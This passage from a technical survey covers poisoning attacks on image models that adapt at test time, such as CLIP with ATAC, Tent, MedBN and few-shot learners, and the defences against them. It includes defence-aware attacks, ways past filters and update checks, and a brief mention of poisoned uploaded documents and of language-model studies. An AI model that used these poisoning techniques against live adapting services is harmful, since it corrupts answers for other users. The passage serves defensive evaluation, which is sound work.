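### A 2025 defence and attacks that account for it

The same gap appears in newer work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) proposes a defence that makes five copies of the incoming image by flipping and rotating it, then compares the image's position in CLIP's feature space with those of the copies. If the differences all point in much the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves its features a long way in that direction. The weights stay fixed, so ATAC is not strictly an adapting model, but an attacker still has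 to account for a correction that depends on the input.

Under ordinary PGD with a limit of 4 levels out of 255, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy across 13 datasets, compared with 0.1% for undefended CLIP. ATAC scored only 60.2% on clean images, so attacked images were easier for it to classify than clean ones. Su and Balogh traced this to the attack's loss, which pushes an image directly away from its true class, in a direction the correction can detect and reverse. On six of the datasets, a much larger limit raised accuracy from about 81% to 89%, a warning sign that the attack is unsuitable. An attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, which never uses the true label, reduced ATAC's accuracy to 35.4% without simulating the correction.

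They also designed two attacks that simulate the whole defence, replacing its on-off threshold with a steep logistic curve. The first keeps the correction from switching on, and the second switches it on and then makes the corrected prediction wrong. On a mostly different set of six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 76.7% under ordinary PGD, 24.3% under the first attack and 7.2% under the second. The attacks took only ten steps and about 0.65 seconds per image, so a longer search might reduce accuracy further.

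Many developers still test only against attackers who don't know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) assumes an attacker who has CLIP's weights but is unaware of the test-time step, and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls a similar assumption realistic because the base model is public. The assumption is reasonable for some attackers, but ATAC's results show that such tests reveal little about attackers who do know about the defence.

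### The same inputs with updating on and off

None of these comparisons shows how much of the damage comes from the update itself. For that, the tester needs four runs: altered and unaltered inputs, each with updating on and off. If $E$ is the error on the queries being scored, the update's contribution to the damage is

$$\big(E_{\text{on, altered}} - E_{\text{on, unaltered}}\big) - \big(E_{\text{off, altered}} - E_{\text{off, unaltered}}\big).$$

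Su and colleagues' figures for the high-entropy attack on CIFAR-10-C give an example.

| | Unaltered inputs | Altered inputs | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, updating on | 19.7 | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA, updating on | 16.5 | 17.5 | about 1 |
| Model with updating off | 43.8 | 43.8 | 0 |

With updating off, one user's images can't affect another's, so the attack's entire 54.2-point effect came through Tent's update. An operator deciding whether to switch updating off should compare each method's total error, rather than the attack's effect, with the frozen model's 43.8% error.

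The second bracket matters when altered inputs affect the answer other than through the update, for example because the model also classifies them. In the one-parameter model, the input 2 has a loss of 0.5 with updating off and 0.18 after one update, while the unaltered input 1 has a loss of zero either way. The formula gives −0.32, so the update reduced the damage. A tester who ran only the updating version would have wrongly attributed the 0.18 loss to the update.

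The runs must share everything else: starting parameters, input order, batch membership and random numbers. "Off" here means the model neither takes gradient steps nor re-estimates its batch statistics.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested language models the same way. They compared matched sessions on four models and found that attack success was on average 13 percentage points higher when updating was on.

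Testing the adapting and frozen versions on identical inputs isolates the effect of the update, but it doesn't establish which version is safer. Inputs designed for the adapting version may be poor attacks on the frozen one, and an attacker would choose new inputs for it. To compare their safety, the tester has to run the strongest available attack on each, as Croce and colleagues did.

### A protocol for the comparison

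A fair comparison between an update attack and a static one needs the following steps.

1. Set equal budgets before searching. Both attacks get the same limit on each input, the same number of altered inputs and the same places in the stream. Harmless queries count too, as in Su and colleagues' benchmark. Equal numbers of search steps can still mean very unequal computation, so the tester should also let the static attack use the time saved for more steps and restarts.
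2. Run a static baseline. Craft adversarial examples on the frozen model, keep those with the highest loss even if they failed, and feed them to the adapting model. If the learner receives labels, attach the correct ones, as in the swap attack.
3. Run a random baseline with the same limit. Optimised perturbations often push pixels to the limit, so moving every pixel up or down by the full amount at random is a fairer match than mild noise. Repeat it with several draws.
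4. Score all attacks on data that played no part in the search. In Oldewage and colleagues' white-box test, scoring on the seed queries would have made the joint attack look almost ten points stronger. If the tester picks the best of several restarts, that choice needs its own data too.
5. Test transfer in stages, starting with a model that differs only in its random starting weights, then changing the training recipe and finally the architecture. Send the static and random inputs to each model as well. Because clean accuracy varies between models, report the drop as a share of it. With half of the CIFAR-100 support images altered, the joint attack removed 93% of the surrogate's accuracy but 28% of the second extractor's.
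6. Repeat every run with updating on and off.

The tester should use the same tasks for all attacks and analyse the difference between their results on each task, which removes much of the noise caused by variation in task difficulty. If those differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes about 220 tasks to estimate their average to within two points at 95% confidence.

If random perturbations do as much harm as optimised ones, either the update is unstable or the search has failed. If the static baseline matches the update attack, the attacker gains nothing from simulating the update, though the model may still be easy to poison. If the update attack does more harm than the baseline only when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, its advantage depends on details of that model that an outside attacker may not know.

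## Protecting the update and testing the protection

An operator who wants a model to keep adapting can protect it in four ways: choosing which inputs the update may use, changing how the model computes statistics from them, limiting how far a step can move the parameters, and limiting how long a change lasts. Each protection leaves other attacks possible. For example, an image that a filter excludes from the gradient step may still count towards the batch mean. A tester therefore has to attack the protected model with a search that simulates the protection.

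### Filtering the inputs

EATA and several other successors of Tent skip images on which the model is uncertain. Park and colleagues tested whether this kind of filtering, designed to keep out noisy images, also keeps out malicious ones. They used batches in which 20% of the images were malicious. After filtering by entropy or confidence, malicious images still made up at least 15% of what remained, because the attack tends to produce images that the model classifies confidently.

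Such a filter also acts only on the gradient step, while the Distribution Invading Attack works through shared batch statistics. The attack succeeded in 75.1% of trials against a version of EATA and 72.4% against Tent, which has no filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can aim for confident wrong answers. Su and colleagues tested this with their low-entropy attack, which harmed EATA more than their high-entropy attack did.

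Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, admit every image but change what the model learns from it. Their wrapper, SAFER, makes several random copies of each image, all smoothed in some way, and compares the model's internal features across the original and the copies. It discards the version whose features agree least with the others, pools the predictions on the rest, and passes the result to the method it wraps, such as Tent. Smoothing should weaken an adversarial perturbation, so if an image has been attacked, the unsmoothed original should agree least with the other versions. On three image benchmarks, SAFER made several adaptation methods more resistant to attack while keeping clean accuracy competitive.

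The agreement score is an average over the batch, so a few altered images among many clean ones may not lower the original version's score enough for SAFER to discard it. The attacks in these tests were also black-box, prepared in advance on a surrogate. An attacker who knew about SAFER would optimise each perturbation over many random smoothed copies, as in expectation over transformation, until all the versions agreed on the wrong answer and the weighting favoured the attacker.

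A few-shot learner adapts to so few examples that an operator can check every set. In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who replaces all five support images of one class, so that the learner fails on that class whatever the other classes are. The poisoned images were suspiciously alike. Given four of the support images, one classifier recognised the fifth as the same class 78.3% of the time when the images were clean and 100% of the time when they were poisoned.

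The proposed check sets one support image aside as a query $q'$, passes the other four, $S'$, through a filter $r$, and measures how much the classifier's scores $h$ for the query change:

$$U_{\text{adv}} = \big\|\,h(r(S'),\,q') - h(S',\,q')\,\big\|_1.$$

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Rebuilding hardly changes the scores for clean images, but it destroys the fine pattern that makes poisoned images alike. At the main attack strengths, a randomly chosen poisoned set scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 94% to 99.9% of the time, across three classifiers and two datasets. Detection was less reliable when the attacker altered only one of the five images, though that attack also did less harm.

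Tan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker would include the filter in the search and look for images that remain alike after filtering. The filter is an autoencoder, which is differentiable, so this takes more computation but no new method.

### Replacing the mean with a median

Every value affects a mean in proportion to its size, whereas a median depends only on the middle value. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 across five images, so that the mean and median are both 2. If an attacker changes one of the 2s to 10, the mean rises to 3.6 and the median stays at 2. If the attacker uses 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 201.6 and the median is still 2. An attacker who controls two of the five values can raise the median to 3 but cannot move it outside the range of the other three. An attacker who controls three has a majority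 and can set the median to any value.

Park and colleagues built MedBN on this property in 2024. In each batch-normalisation layer, it replaces the mean of channel $c$ with the median $\eta_c$ and measures the spread around that:

$$\eta_c = \mathrm{median}(z), \qquad \rho_c^2 = \mathrm{mean}\big((z - \eta_c)^2\big).$$

The spread is still a mean, so one extreme value can inflate it without limit. In the example, the honest value 3 normalises to 1.58 before the attack. With the 10 in the batch, it normalises to −0.18 under ordinary normalisation and 0.28 under MedBN, which preserves the sign but loses most of the magnitude. Replacing the spread with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from $\eta_c$) would remove this weakness. The table shows how all three versions performed when the model only re-estimated its statistics. The attacker controlled 40 images in each batch of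 200 on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C.

| Benchmark | Centre and spread | Error without attack (%) | Targeted attack succeeds (%) | Error under indiscriminate attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean, ordinary | 14.9 | 83.9 | 31.0 |
| | MedBN | 15.2 | 19.2 | 22.3 |
| | Median, median deviation | 18.4 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean, ordinary | 40.1 | 91.8 | 59.8 |
| | MedBN | 40.8 | 2.8 | 48.6 |
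| | Median, median deviation | 46.1 | 0.1 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-C | Mean, ordinary | 66.6 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| | MedBN | 69.6 | 0.4 | 69.7 |
| | Median, median deviation | 85.1 | 0.3 | 85.0 |

MedBN lowers accuracy by less than a point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about three points on ImageNet-C. The version that uses only medians blocks targeted attacks more often, but it is so much less accurate without an attack that MedBN makes fewer errors even under an indiscriminate attack.

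A bounded shift can still do harm. If honest activations follow a bell curve and the attacker's values all lie above them, a 20% share of the batch moves the median by about a third of a standard deviation, and a 40% share moves it by almost one standard deviation. On CIFAR-10-C, an attacker who controlled 80 of the 200 images redirected the target in 38.3% of trials and raised the error on honest images to 34.2%.

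Park and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of MedBN and used medians in the simulated update. They also tried what they call an adaptive attack, which adds a penalty for any gap between the median of the malicious images and that of the honest ones. Against Tent with MedBN, it succeeded in 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% for the ordinary attack. The penalty discourages the one-sided shift that moves a median, and an attacker could drop it, so the lower rate adds no evidence of robustness.

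A median passes gradient only to the middle value, so most malicious activations get no gradient through it and the search has to work mainly through the spread. A better attack could apply BPDA with a smooth approximation of the median, or search without gradients. The two attacks on MedBN did neither, so their reported success rates may be too low.

### Mixing in the training statistics

Wu and colleagues tested three countermeasures to their own attack. The simplest reduces the batch's influence by mixing its statistics with those from training, as Schneider and colleagues did to make the statistics of small batches more stable. The training statistics get a weight of $\tau$ and the batch statistics get $1 - \tau$. For a batch of 200 images, $\tau = 0.6$ gives the training statistics the same weight as 300 additional images.

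In the earlier example, ten of 200 images produced the value 10, which turned an honest activation of 0.4 into −0.04. If the training statistics have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving them a weight of $\tau = 0.6$ turns the activation into 0.12 instead, so it stays positive. But mixing only reduces the attacker's influence on the mean to 40% of its original size. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can restore that influence by using 2.5 times as many images or more extreme ones. With a median, a minority of images cannot push the result outside the range of honest values.

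On ImageNet-C, accuracy on corrupted images began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6. With $\tau$ at 0.6 and an adversarially trained base model, 20 malicious images redirected the target's prediction in about 20% of trials. Using training statistics alone removes the attack route but also ruins the adaptation, lowering accuracy by 15 to 50 points for the methods that Wu and colleagues tested.

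The next countermeasure came from comparing the statistics of attacked and honest batches, layer by layer. In a ResNet-50 with 53 normalisation layers, they were far apart only in the last few layers and close in nearly all the others. Fixing the statistics of the last eight layers at their training values, with $\tau = 0.6$ elsewhere, lowered the attack's success rate against a standard model by about 40 points when the attacker had 20 images. Fixing up to 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points. With 40 malicious images, the two measures together lowered the success rate against the standard model by only about 20 points.

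An attacker who knows which layers are fixed would try to do the damage in earlier ones. Park and colleagues re-tested the countermeasures on more severely corrupted images, with an attacker who knows the defence. With 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the targeted attack succeeded in 32.2% of trials. Under the indiscriminate attack, the error on benign images was 77.3%, not far below the unprotected model's 81.5%. Adding MedBN lowered the targeted attack's success rate to 1.1% and the error under the indiscriminate attack to 69.2%.

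The third countermeasure is to start from an adversarially trained model. On ImageNet-C this lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when the attacker had eight images, but an attacker with 32 images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Without adaptation, the robust models were about ten points less accurate on corrupted images than the standard one, but with adaptation the gap almost disappeared. Robust models did better than the standard one on CIFAR-10-C and worse on CIFAR-100-C.

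Wu and colleagues ran most of these tests on models that only re-estimate their statistics, because their main attack does not exploit the gradient step. The results therefore provide little evidence about protecting parameters that persist.

### Limiting the step

An operator can cap how far one update moves the parameters. In the one-parameter model, an input of 2 lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8 in one step. With a cap of 0.02 per update, the attacker needs ten such inputs to do the same damage. The cap also slows adaptation to legitimate inputs, and an attacker who knows its size can keep every step just below it. The cap is most useful when the attacker can send only a few inputs.

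A cap does not protect against damage done through batch statistics. Park and colleagues found that malicious images crafted to exploit those statistics produced small gradients. Sharpness-aware training guards against large, noisy gradients by steering the model towards parameters where the loss is flat, and they concluded that it does not stop this attack. Images crafted to change the parameters could produce quite different gradients.

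A model can also limit the effect of one bad update by serving its users from a slow running average of its recent parameters. The same idea applied to batch statistics gave mixed results. Park and colleagues tested a running average that started from the training statistics and gave each new batch a weight of 0.2. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded in 18.2% of trials, compared with 83.9% for batch statistics alone. But under an indiscriminate attack, the error on benign images was 21.7% when the attacker poisoned one batch and 28.8% when the attacker poisoned all of them. An attacker who knows about the average can keep sending poisoned inputs until it shifts.

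A defender can also train the learner against simulated attacks. For a few-shot learner with starting parameters $\theta$ and step size $\alpha$, this *adversarial meta-training* solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L_{\text{query}}\big(U_\alpha(\theta,\, S+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Each step of the defender's training runs the attacker's search, and each round of that search runs the learner's update $U_\alpha$ on the altered support set $S+\delta$. If the simulated attack takes 100 rounds, each training step takes over a hundred times as much computation as usual, so a defender is tempted to simulate a weak attack.

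A small example shows how such training may make a learner more robust by making it learn less from its examples. Suppose a learner starts at 0 and moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its single support example, which equals the target when clean. Nine tasks in ten have the target 0, and the rest have +1 or −1. Without attacks, the best fraction is 1, which gives no error. If an attacker can then shift the support example by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25. Training against that attack lowers $\alpha$ to 0.2 and the error under attack to 0.09, but the average error on clean tasks rises from 0 to 0.064, all of it on the tasks that needed adaptation.

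An attacker who knows about the training would search longer or alter more images than the simulated attacker did. Tan and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-learning approach to robust few-shot classification by Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein. Evaluators of such a learner should alter support images as well as queries, because it can be robust to changes in one but not the other.

### Resets and retraining

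A reset returns the model to its original parameters, so it limits how long damage lasts. It cannot undo answers the model has already given, and it would have made little difference to Park and colleagues' attack on one chosen image, which needed only a single poisoned batch. Resetting after every batch did not protect DENT either.

Frequent resets also discard useful adaptation, and they can bring back a period when the model is easier to attack. Each restart of Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation, for example, gives an attacker another chance to send the early images that influence adaptation most. An attacker who can predict the resets would send poisoned inputs just after each one, so a test should start attacks at several points between resets.

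Su and colleagues list a milder version, random restoration, among their promising protections. It returns a few randomly chosen parameters to their original values after each update. If each parameter has a 1% chance of restoration per update, half of the parameters that a poisoned batch changed will have returned after 69 updates. An attacker who pushes steadily in one direction can keep parameters an average of about 99 steps from their original values, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who knows about the restoration would poison the stream continually. Su and colleagues' benchmark comes close to testing this, because half of its stream is poisoned. The other protections on their list are confidence thresholds, data augmentation and averaged parameters.

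The most drastic reset is to train a new network. Chen and colleagues did this for every test set, using adversarial training and fresh random numbers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.5%, compared with 87.7% for a fixed network. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

| Attack on the retrained network | Handwritten digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, transferred | 96.1 | 72.1 |
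| PGD, transferred | 96.5 | 59.1 |
| Fixed Point Attack | 95.5 | 58.6 |
| Greedy Model Space Attack, average | 94.3 | 54.1 |
| Greedy Model Space Attack, minimum | 95.5 | 57.8 |
| Fixed network under AutoAttack, for comparison | 86.6 | 45.3 |

This is one of the better-tested protections, because the attacker knew about the retraining and practised on ten such networks. Fresh randomness is not enough by itself. DANN was also retrained from scratch, but without adversarial training, and the Greedy Model Space Attack broke it.

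The main drawback is that the method needs a full adversarial training run for every test set, which rules it out for most live services. The experiment also appears to train the new networks without the perturbed images. It therefore tests whether those images fool a network the attacker has never seen, but doesn't test whether they could poison a network that learns from them.

### Isolating users

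If every user has a separate copy of the model, with separate statistics and parameters, one user's inputs cannot change another's answers. This protection follows from the design, so testing it only requires checking that nothing is shared. Adapting to one image at a time and then resetting also prevents users from affecting each other, but Wu and colleagues note that single-image methods usually work less well, because a batch carries more information about the new conditions. Giving each user a copy is a compromise, since a user who sends many images can still fill a batch.

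A later stage can reintroduce sharing between users, as the server's averaging does in the federated system that Iftee and colleagues attacked. An operator who isolates users has to give up that averaging or defend it separately.

If users are isolated, opening more accounts would gain an attacker nothing. An attacker who knows this would try to get harmful material into the victim's own inputs, for instance through a passage in a document the victim will upload. A test should therefore include one poisoned input in an honest user's otherwise clean stream.

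### Checking an update before keeping it

An operator can keep a small set of trusted, labelled examples, score each updated model on them and discard any update that lowers the score too far. In the one-parameter model, an attacker can send 0.5 twenty times and then 4. If the operator tolerates a loss of up to 0.1 on the honest query, the check accepts the first twenty updates but rejects the last, which would raise the loss to 1.03. The check works only if it runs before the updated model answers anyone.

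Neither the tests of MedBN nor the countermeasures to the Distribution Invading Attack include such a check, so their results don't show how much it would help. Published attacks do suggest how an informed attacker would get past it. The stealthy version of the Distribution Invading Attack lowered accuracy on other images by only about two points. On 500 trusted images that the model classifies with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a two-point drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Comparing answers on the same images before and after the update reduces the noise, but the trusted images still don't include the one the attacker targets.

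The trusted images also have to resemble current inputs. An update that improves accuracy on foggy photographs may lower it on clear ones, and a check that uses only clear photographs would reject the update. For models that re-estimate batch statistics, the operator must score the trusted images with the statistics from the users' batch, because a separate batch of trusted images would produce clean statistics and hide the damage.

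If the operator compares each updated model with the previous version and allows a loss of half a point, an attacker can cause that loss at every update, which adds up to ten points over twenty updates. Comparing every version with the original model on the same trusted images prevents this accumulation.
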